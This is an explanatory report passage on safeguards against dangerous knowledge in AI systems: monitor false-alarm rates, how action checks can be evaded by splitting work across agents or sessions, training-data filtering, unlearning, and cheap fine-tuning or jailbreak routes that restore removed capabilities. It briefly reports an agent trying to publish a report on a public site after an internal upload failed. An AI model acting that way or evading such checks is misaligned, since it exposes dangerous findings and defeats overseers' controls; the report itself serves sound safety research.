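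They cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 as evidence that these skills are common. This is weak evidence about people working alone, because those students had teachers and several years to learn. The trial supports their claim better, since 55% of the internet group managed to grow living cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But almost no one completed the whole sequence, so the dispute depends on how much of it a real attacker would need, which the trial was not designed to answer.

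Another possibility is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the manual part to as much as 41%, although they may also have been better at laboratory work.

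Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based tasks, novices with AI models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. Planning a complete experiment remains difficult for models. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of experimental design in molecular biology, the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full procedure. Its failures came more often from bad reasoning about the experiment, such as leaving out a control, than from a lack of basic facts, which was rare.

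Automation could also remove some of the manual barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. The person making a request needs much less skill than before, although people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved no cells or animals. AutoDNA simulates each set of instructions before running it, which can catch errors such as a measurement scheduled before the sample is in place. Turner notes that the simulation does not detect misuse, and that somebody has to assess the proposed experiment as a whole to do so.

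Attacking software takes hardly any manual skill. A thief who knows about the payment flaw needs only a computer and an account to exploit it. The laboratory results are therefore no reason to expect that dangerous knowledge about software or cryptography will be hard to use.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that 1 step in 100,000 is harmful, and that a check catches 99% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million steps, the check would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. A reviewer would get about 100 false alarms for each true one, and would never see the harmful step that the check missed.

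The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The second row of the table uses the error rates Anthropic measured for its classifier and the same invented rate of harm.

| Harmful steps | Share of harmful steps caught | Share of harmless steps flagged | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 83% | 0.4% | about 480 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.001% | about 1 |
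| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | about 1 |

Nobody knows the true rate of harmful steps. OpenAI's monitor raised moderate alerts in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, and each run contains many steps, so a low rate per step is plausible.

Anthropic avoids most of the burden of false alarms by sending the refusal back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. The system involves a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, so a typical false alarm leads to one retry. This works well when there is another way to do the job, but less well for a report that may contain dangerous knowledge, because somebody has to read the report and decide who may see it. At five minutes each, 100 false alarms would take over eight hours to review, and the reviewer would probably become careless long before the end, as Anthropic's testers did.

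The last row of the table suggests that a company can keep the strictest review for the few steps where harm is more likely, such as sending a finding outside the company. The reviewer then gets fewer alarms, and a larger share of them are real. But everything earlier, including most of what the agent reads and writes down, gets less attention.

### Where action checks fall short

A check that usually works is often good enough for mistakes that someone can reverse, but a disclosure can't be reversed. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic's classifier blocked the attempt, but in a test with 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders, it missed 5.7%. If each attempt had that chance of succeeding, independently of the others, a dozen attempts would more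 likely than not produce at least one leak.

Tightening the check after a leak doesn't help either. METR makes a related point about releasing models. A developer can release a model, study it further and strengthen the safeguards later, but only if the release is reversible and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can do this, but later safeguards can't contain a finding that is already public.

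Harmless steps can also add up to something dangerous. An agent helping a museum plan a renovation might read the floor plan, the guards' rota, the delivery schedule and the manual for the alarm system. The museum has good reasons to let it see each of these. A summary that combines them would be very useful to a burglar, though no single step deserved a refusal. A monitor that reviews the whole session is more likely to detect the danger than one that judges each step alone. It is much less likely to do so if the agent gathers the documents over several weeks, or if four agents read one each and a fifth writes the summary.

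Knowledge also lasts longer than the permissions that applied when the agent acquired it. The payment agent might work in a sandbox without internet access and leave a note about the flaw in a shared folder. A week later, another agent with permission to post publicly might read the note while preparing an announcement. Both agents would have stayed within their permissions. Some systems check what passes between agents. When a helper agent finishes a job for Claude Code, the classifier reviews the actions it took, but if it finds a problem, it attaches a warning and still delivers the results. That is reasonable for work that may contain errors, but it still passes any dangerous knowledge in the results to the agent that receives them.

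Finally, an agent's permissions do not bind the people who read its report. An employee can forward the report, discuss it at a conference or take a copy to another job, and the sandbox cannot prevent it. Other controls apply to people, including employment contracts, criminal law and, in biology, the screening of DNA orders. The company that runs the agent can restrict who receives the report, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with their cryptographic findings. After that, containment depends on those readers' discretion and on controls that other people run.

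## What happens when a model is never trained on the dangerous material?

An agent can't reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned. If that knowledge is already written down, a developer can try to keep a model from learning it by filtering the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in unusual detail in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a joint project of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models. Anyone can run such a model without a monitor, and the developer can't recall it, so any protection must be in the weights.

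### Choosing what to remove

The team used 24,453 scientific papers on dual-use biology, which experts had collected for an earlier project, as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A language model read most of these papers and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The final list had 6,178 terms, and the team flagged any document containing two or more of them as suspect. Looking up words takes so little computation that the team could check 410 million web documents, 91.6% of which passed.

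In one test, the list of terms flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless, which is not surprising when the terms include "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". A second stage can recover some of the harmless ones. For this stage, the team trained a small language model as a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents and used it to score each flagged document. They set the threshold so low that a score of about 1% was enough to remove a document.

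The team then compared two filters. The strong filter used the word list alone and removed every document it flagged, which came to 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the more scientific material used at the end of training. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way, but in the final material it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, so it removed only 5.0%. The team replaced the removed documents with others that the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the training data about the same. Even the most thorough version of the filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

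Filtering produces a collection of the removed documents, which is what someone would need to put the knowledge back into a model. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but not this collection.

### What the filtered models still knew

The team trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, and were weaker than other open models of that size. The team tested their knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological threats. It covers only background knowledge, so a high score does not mean that a model could help anyone make a weapon.

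The test is also easy to game. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models got at least half the answers right without seeing the questions. The team therefore threw out the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way. In a separate version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

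| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related biology, answers rated one at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge exam (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance when they had to rate answers one at a time, but it removed only around half of their advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice version. Some of the remaining advantage may be test-taking skill, since a model can often rule out a bad option without knowing the subject.

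General ability hardly changed. The model with the weak filter scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one, mostly because it gained seven points on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. I see no obvious reason why training on less virology would help with that, so I wouldn't read much into differences of a point or two. A virologist might notice losses that these tests miss, because the filters removed a lot of ordinary virology along with their intended targets.

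### Trying to put the knowledge back

The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on the original collection of papers for 10,000 steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. This exposed the models to about 305 million tokens of the material that the filter had removed. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as the best such safeguard the team tested.

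The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model further to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Before any tampering, the two performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly ahead on multiple choice and filtering slightly ahead when the models rated each answer separately. But even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on threat-related biology did not change. Companies routinely fine-tune open models for their own purposes, so they could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

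Filtering and circuit breaking also work together. Models with both were harder to attack with worked examples in the prompt or with direct interference in their internal signals. Filtered models still answered well when given a passage containing the answer, and circuit breaking helps with this weakness.

The team also tried training filtered models on biology papers rewritten to contain false information, expecting that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This gave no convincing improvement, and the models' scores on threat-related biology often rose. The team suspects that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

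Filtering also seems to suit dangerous knowledge better than tendencies such as rudeness. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such tendencies need no special knowledge, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents.

### The same test on proteins

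In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere published a less encouraging result. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from sentences. These models are trained to predict amino acids that have been hidden in a sequence. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do.

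Developers usually release these models with open weights, and their preferred safeguard has been to filter the training data. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. The open version of ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. But Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reported with several universities and research groups that harmful knowledge may persist inside models like Evo 2 and that common techniques can recover it. Another team improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, though, so it was unclear how much ability the filter had removed.

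Maiwald and colleagues compared models trained with and without data filters, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the training sequences. Wider filters removed all viruses that infect eukaryotes (0.26%), then all viruses (0.88%), and finally all viruses plus similar proteins from other organisms (4.8%). For the largest models, they used only the two widest filters.

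As intended, the filters made the models worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins and left them about as good on everything else. The effect grew with model size. One test compared predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved these predictions, but models trained without viruses got only 36% of the improvement for viral proteins that models trained with viruses did, compared with 99% for non-viral proteins. Widening the filter had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences made the damage to viral predictions only 1.6 times as large.

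However, most of the loss came from one family of viruses, the Retroviridae, which includes HIV. In the largest model trained without viral data, this family accounted for about 78% of the measured loss in predicting hidden amino acids. It was also the only family for which the team could be confident that predictions about mutations had got worse, probably because the unfiltered model was best at this family and filtering could therefore reduce its performance there the most. An average can therefore make a filter look more useful than it is against a particular virus, since removing the data changes little if the unfiltered model never learned much about that virus.

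The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences, and models of every size recovered nearly everything they had lost. The 3-billion-parameter model cost the most to fine-tune, at 47 to 79 US dollars for 12 to 20 hours on one H100 AI chip. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with the gain. Maiwald and colleagues recognised that their conclusion could be an information hazard. They published it to show that other safeguards are needed, but withheld the models and the fine-tuning code.

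The researchers trained each model only once and for less time than the original models of this type. Longer training would probably have made the filters more effective. They also measured the models' predictions about proteins, which are only an indirect measure of the ability to cause harm.

### Why filtering looks both strong and cheap to undo

These two results are compatible because one team compared filtering with other safeguards and the other estimated what an attacker would pay. Maiwald and colleagues also applied their method to the *Deep Ignorance* attack and estimated that one full run costs about 50 dollars. At that rate, the few hundred steps that defeat most other safeguards would cost a dollar or two. Filtering therefore makes an attack many times more expensive, but the total cost is still very low.

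O'Brien and colleagues treat the 10,000 steps as a range over which their models resisted fine-tuning, while Maiwald and colleagues treat them as roughly the number needed to recover the lost performance. The difference hardly matters to the argument, because doubling the length of the attack would cost only another 50 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning probably has the equipment and skill for thousands.

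Fine-tuning takes little compute because the attacker doesn't have to repeat the original training. The attack used 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the number the models had already been trained on. Even with filtering, the original training covers language and a good deal of general biology, so fine-tuning only has to add the missing material.

Besides computing power, an attacker needs the model's weights and the data. The weights are free if the model is open and must otherwise be stolen. Text and proteins differ most in how hard the data is to get. Viral sequences are mostly in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding them out of their estimate. For text, somebody has to know which documents matter. The project that supplied the biology papers spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that a truly dangerous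 collection would be harder to assemble. But they don't know how good it would have to be, and an attacker might manage with a much rougher one.

A filtered model can regain some of the missing ability without the withheld data, though this is harder. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins alone, its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model improved too, so it stayed ahead. But removing some viral families did little damage to predictions about the rest. This suggests that the models learned each family mainly from its own data, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to control the data at source.

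### What happens as models grow

All of these models are small compared with the ones that run today's research agents. The published evidence so far suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger, even though a larger model might learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or infer more from the rest of its training data.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. For example, a token filter can hide the one mention of a disease in a news report about a drought and keep the rest. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than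 removing documents.

They measured the slowdown by working out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model did. At the largest size, removing documents made learning medicine about 30 times less efficient, and removing tokens made it more than 7,000 times less efficient. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

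The figure of 7,000 describes how little medicine a model learns from text with the medicine taken out. It doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing, because an attacker would supply medical text. Rathi and Radford tested that too, and compared filtering with a leading unlearning method. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned one, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. So the advantage of filtering over later safeguards depends a lot on how the developer filters and which safeguard filtering is compared with.

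An ignorant model might also be harder to control, because it may not recognise a subject it should refuse to discuss. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the model that had never seen medical tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions, but the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. None of the filtered models was good at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily teach them to discuss neurology but not infectious disease.

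Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model mostly learns grammar and common phrases, which it can get from any text, while a larger one also learns facts about a subject, which a filter can withhold. If this explanation is right, the trend should continue in still larger models, but the team did not test any as large as the leading commercial models.

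Anthropic's experiment had a modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and reported a 33% reduction in harmful capability. That figure measures the drop in the model's advantage over guessing. On a test where guessing scores 25%, the model scored 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it. The filter caused no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code, mathematics or prose.

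The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. The company tried six ways of detecting harmful documents and scored most of them on examples written by a language model. The method with the best score took too much computation to run on every document, so the team used it only to check documents that a lighter classifier had flagged. This combination failed, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the test of harmful knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data. The filter probably failed because real documents were too different from the invented examples.

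### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous documents, and it leaves a developer with a single model that lacks the dangerous knowledge no matter who uses it. Another approach is to train on the dangerous material but confine what the model learns from it to parameters that the developer can delete.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues developed the basic method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). During training, a model makes predictions, and an algorithm works out how to change each parameter to improve them. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes, depending on the text. In one experiment, the team added neurons to a small model and trained it on children's stories, directing most of what it learned from stories about forests and trees into the new neurons. They then deleted those neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories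 to repair the damage.

The method has a useful side effect, which the team calls absorption. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, it tends to pick up unlabelled material on the same subject. In another model, the team directed only the word "California" to one place in the network, and unlabelled related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too. Filtering lacks this benefit, because the whole model learns from any document the filter misses.

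*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method and used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, the resulting model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. It needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, about as many as the filtered models and seven times as many as a model that had gone through unlearning. The method required about 6% more computing. In tests with Spanish and English stories, a filter that missed even a small share of the Spanish ones soon let the model learn Spanish, while the improved method degraded more slowly.

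Roland and colleagues turned this into a form of access control. They added small modules to a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text on virology always trains the virology module and only sometimes trains the shared part. The operator can later switch modules on or off for each user, so a vaccine laboratory might get virology but not cybersecurity. One training run produces all 16 possible combinations of the four modules, while filtering would require a separate run for each.

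When the team labelled only half of the training data, the modules did clearly better than filtering. With the relevant modules off, the model was about as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Much of the ability that remained with the modules off reflects general skill with language.

Removable parts have a disadvantage compared with filtering, because the model still learns the dangerous knowledge and stores it in a module. Outsiders can't switch the module back on if the developer deletes it before releasing the model. But a developer who keeps it for trusted users has the complete model on a server, where a thief could copy it, dangerous knowledge included. It is also unclear whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant or agent, because Roland and colleagues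 did not test this.

### A closed model working as a research agent

Filtering is more durable when a developer keeps a model's weights private. Unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, anyone who wants to restore the missing knowledge with 80 dollars of fine-tuning has to steal the weights first. The developer can also add monitors and action checks to a closed model, and filtering can back them up. If a user tricks the model into ignoring its instructions, it still can't recite facts it never learned.

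Leaving dangerous material out of training could support a limited inability argument in a safety case. The argument is limited because the model would still have to fail dangerous tasks after fine-tuning, and a red team with the right data could probably restore the missing knowledge for less than the cost of a day's work. The developer would then have to argue that real attackers lack either the weights or the data, which is more a claim about security than about what the model doesn't know.

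The larger problem for an agent is that its job is to find things out, so during a task it may read or work out what the filter removed from its training. A filter also cannot remove dangerous knowledge that nobody has discovered yet. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported were not in any document, so a filter could have prevented their discovery only by removing much of the mathematics behind them, which would have left the model of little use to a cryptographer.

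The same trade-off arises in biology. A member of Anthropic's safeguards staff has explained why the company decided against relying on filtering training data to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific material had little effect, and the company expected a filter broad enough to work to make its models much less useful to scientists. It also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research. Anthropic has not published the experiments behind this decision, so outsiders can't tell whether a better filter would have changed it.

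O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could recover some of the lost usefulness by training one filtered model for everyone and letting it consult a database of dual-use material only when it works for a trusted user. A filtered model's ability to use whatever it reads is otherwise a weakness, but here it is an advantage because the developer can decide case by case what to show it.

Developers also have to filter the data they use in later training, including any logs of agents' work. Otherwise, the next version of a model could learn dangerous material that an agent looked up for a trusted user, and it would then have that knowledge when working with any user.

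## Can dangerous knowledge be removed after it has been learned?

If a developer finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model, filtering the data and training again may cost too much. Unlearning changes the existing model instead. Computer scientists first developed it for privacy. When someone asks a company to delete their records, the company may also have to remove the records' influence from a model it trained on them. The surest way is to retrain without those records, and researchers call unlearning "exact" when the resulting model is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained this way.

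Dangerous knowledge is harder to specify than one customer's records. A model learns virology from a huge number of documents, most of them harmless, so a developer who wants to remove that knowledge has to name a subject instead of listing files. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers shouldn't call removing a subject "unlearning". They would keep the word for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, and describe most other work as suppression, editing or something similar. They object partly because a model may still have an answer it no longer gives, so the missing answer doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

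### Erasing knowledge and hiding it

Suppression stops a model from expressing what it knows, while erasure takes the information out of the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure with the help of a harmless fact, that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which the year was 1949, and a model trained there. If a developer in each world erased the fact perfectly, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. In symbols, where Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights and U is the unlearning procedure:

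I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here, I stands for mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. The definition only suits facts that nobody can guess. A model with no memory of the date could still use general knowledge to rule out the Middle Ages, but not to choose between 1948 and 1949.

Deeb and Roger accept that suppression would be good enough if it always held, but point out that a developer can't try every way to bypass it, so tests tend to make it look stronger than it is.

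### The objective in symbols

Most unlearning is further training with an unusual goal. The developer collects a forget set, which is text on the unwanted subject, and a retain set of ordinary text. Training normally lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. A basic method called gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and holds it down on the retain set, by adjusting the weights to minimise

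L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. α sets how strongly the second term protects everything else. If α is too small, the damage spreads, because the same weights also handle ordinary language and nothing limits how far the forget loss can rise. If α is too large, the model forgets very little. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a refinement that gives each forget example less weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it, so that training stops suppressing knowledge the model no longer expresses.

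A good forget set is a hazardous collection, like the documents that a filter removes, so *RepSelect* (2026) uses only public safety benchmarks. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) proposes specifying only what the model should keep and making it forget everything else. That might suit a chatbot that answers questions about train tickets, but it would work badly for a research agent because nobody knows in advance which parts of science the agent will need.

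### Two methods that scramble a model's processing

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of unlearning, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues later used the biology questions to test their filtered models. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of something dangerous, then removed any that seemed sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones.

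Li and colleagues also published an unlearning method. It works on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The original model stays frozen for comparison while a copy learns to minimise two quantities:

- on forget text, ‖h_new(x) − (h_old(x) + c · v)‖²
- on retain text, ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

Here h_old and h_new are the activations of the original model and the copy at one chosen layer, v is a direction and c sets how far to push. The first quantity moves the copy's activations away from their original values on hazardous text, and the second keeps them where they were on all other text. The researchers found v by comparing the original model's activations when a prompt described it as a novice in the subject with its activations when the prompt described it as an expert. Later versions, known as RMU, use a random direction instead. The method changes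 weights in only three layers, so it takes little compute even for fairly large models.

| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, unlearned | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, unlearned | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so the method appears to remove almost all of the targeted knowledge, and the average score for general knowledge falls only slightly. But scores fall sharply in the two subjects closest to the forget set, introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

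The biology scores are also suspiciously low. These questions are easy to game, as the last section showed, so a model that merely lacked the knowledge should score above 30%. The unlearned models probably process such questions badly, which is different from not knowing the answers.

Circuit breaking, the main alternative to filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, works similarly to RMU. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the developer adds low-rank adapters, small trainable adjustments to the weights, at several layers. The developer then trains the adapters to keep the activations on harmless text unchanged and to make those on harmful text orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones. RMU pushes the activations on harmful text towards a chosen target, whereas circuit breaking only requires that they keep nothing of their original direction.

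Neither method rebuilds the model. O'Brien and colleagues cite an earlier study that found fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. If unlearning does the same, a little more fine-tuning should remove the wrapper.

### How researchers test for hidden knowledge

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in the unlearned models by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read the right answers from the models' activations. The probe did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. They took these results as signs that the knowledge had been permanently removed.

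Both tests turned out to be too weak. A probe can only find information that reaches the activations. Deeb and Roger note that people have jailbroken RMU models on which probes fail, using prompts that got around the safeguard.

Retraining a model on the forgotten facts would be a stronger test, but a model that then answers correctly may have just learned the facts again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using unrelated facts, such as the years of different events, so that knowing some wouldn't help in guessing the others. They made a model unlearn all the facts in a set, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining couldn't have taught the model that last fifth, so if the model answered correctly, it must have still had those facts, and the retraining must have undone a general suppression of the whole set.

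They ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. For everything the model had learned in its original training, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same retraining.

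This figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one recovered to 88% of that, or about 53%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model would still have regained about 80% of its original lead over guessing.

Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. When the team turned RMU up so far that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten. The one exception was a set of invented birthdays that the team had fine-tuned into the model just before unlearning, which mostly stayed forgotten under two of the three methods. Recently fine-tuned knowledge may be easier to remove, although this was a single artificial dataset. The result also means that researchers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts, as many do, are likely to overestimate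 how well it works.

Łucki and colleagues, and later Che and colleagues (2025), reached similar conclusions with other attacks. Maiwald and colleagues summarise the three studies as showing that a jailbreak or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore the lost ability at negligible cost. Circuit breaking resisted tampering best of the methods Che and colleagues compared, so O'Brien and colleagues chose it to compare with filtering.

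A failed attack doesn't prove that the knowledge was erased either. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that each fact could remain hidden in a different place in the model, in which case retraining on some facts might not expose the rest. Their test is also limited to separate facts. It can't easily measure whether a skill such as programming has been removed, because learning one part of a skill helps with the others.

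### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

The most promising idea since then is to discard the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first show why the weights matter. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a third model, which started from random weights, to imitate the oracle's outputs until each behaved almost identically to the oracle.

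All three models now behaved as if they had never seen Korean. When the team fine-tuned them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the model that had started from random weights learned about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Perfect behaviour was therefore not evidence that the knowledge had been erased, even when the model had an ideal example to copy.

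In practice a developer has no oracle, since making one would mean filtering the data and training again. The team therefore used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher and distilled it into a fresh student. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, which no longer show the unwanted knowledge, so it has little chance to learn it. These students relearned the knowledge much more slowly than their teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as models trained on filtered data.

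Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the team also developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α (unrelated to the α above) runs from 0 (no damage) towards 1 (almost nothing of the old model left). More damage makes relearning slower, but the repair then takes more computing. At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing to produce. The developer needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying every document.

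Results on the WMDP questions were weaker. UNDO slowed relearning in Google's Gemma-2-2B model but reduced its general knowledge scores by nearly five points, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the model. Large developers could afford far more. Many already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning first would add little to the cost.

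Even if this method worked perfectly, the model would be no harder to fine-tune than one trained on filtered data, so the low-resource attacks described in the last section would still work.

### What has improved since

Unlearning methods keep getting better at lowering scores on tests of dangerous knowledge without harming general ability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on two small models, with slightly better general knowledge. But the same kind of accuracy score misled people about RMU, and it can't show whether the knowledge is gone. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) still describes current techniques as fragile.

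Some newer methods target specific parts of the network. Xu and colleagues describe one that searches for the internal features that represent a concept and edits only the weights connected to them. Knowledge removed this way was harder to relearn than knowledge removed by the methods its developers compared it with, but the method depends on finding all the relevant features.

The survey also lists ways in which unlearning that seemed successful has failed. Asking the same question many times can bring out an answer that asking once doesn't, and so can quantization, a routine step that rounds a model's weights to make it smaller. Someone who has the model from both before and after unlearning can also compare the two to learn what the developer removed. This is another form of Bostrom's attention hazard, and it gives developers a reason not to publish both versions.

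### When the missing knowledge arrives in the prompt

*UnUnlearning*, by Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, argues that even after knowledge has been completely erased from a model, a user can put it back through the prompt. The paper gives the example of a model that has learned six simple features, including "big", "striped" and "gallops". The model has also learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops.

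Now the developer erases the model's knowledge of tigers. The model has to keep "big" and "striped", or it would lose zebras as well. If a user then explains that a certain animal is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. In the paper's terms, the unlearned model with a suitable prompt behaves much like the original model without one. Erasing those features too would prevent this, but it would also damage a great deal of permitted knowledge.

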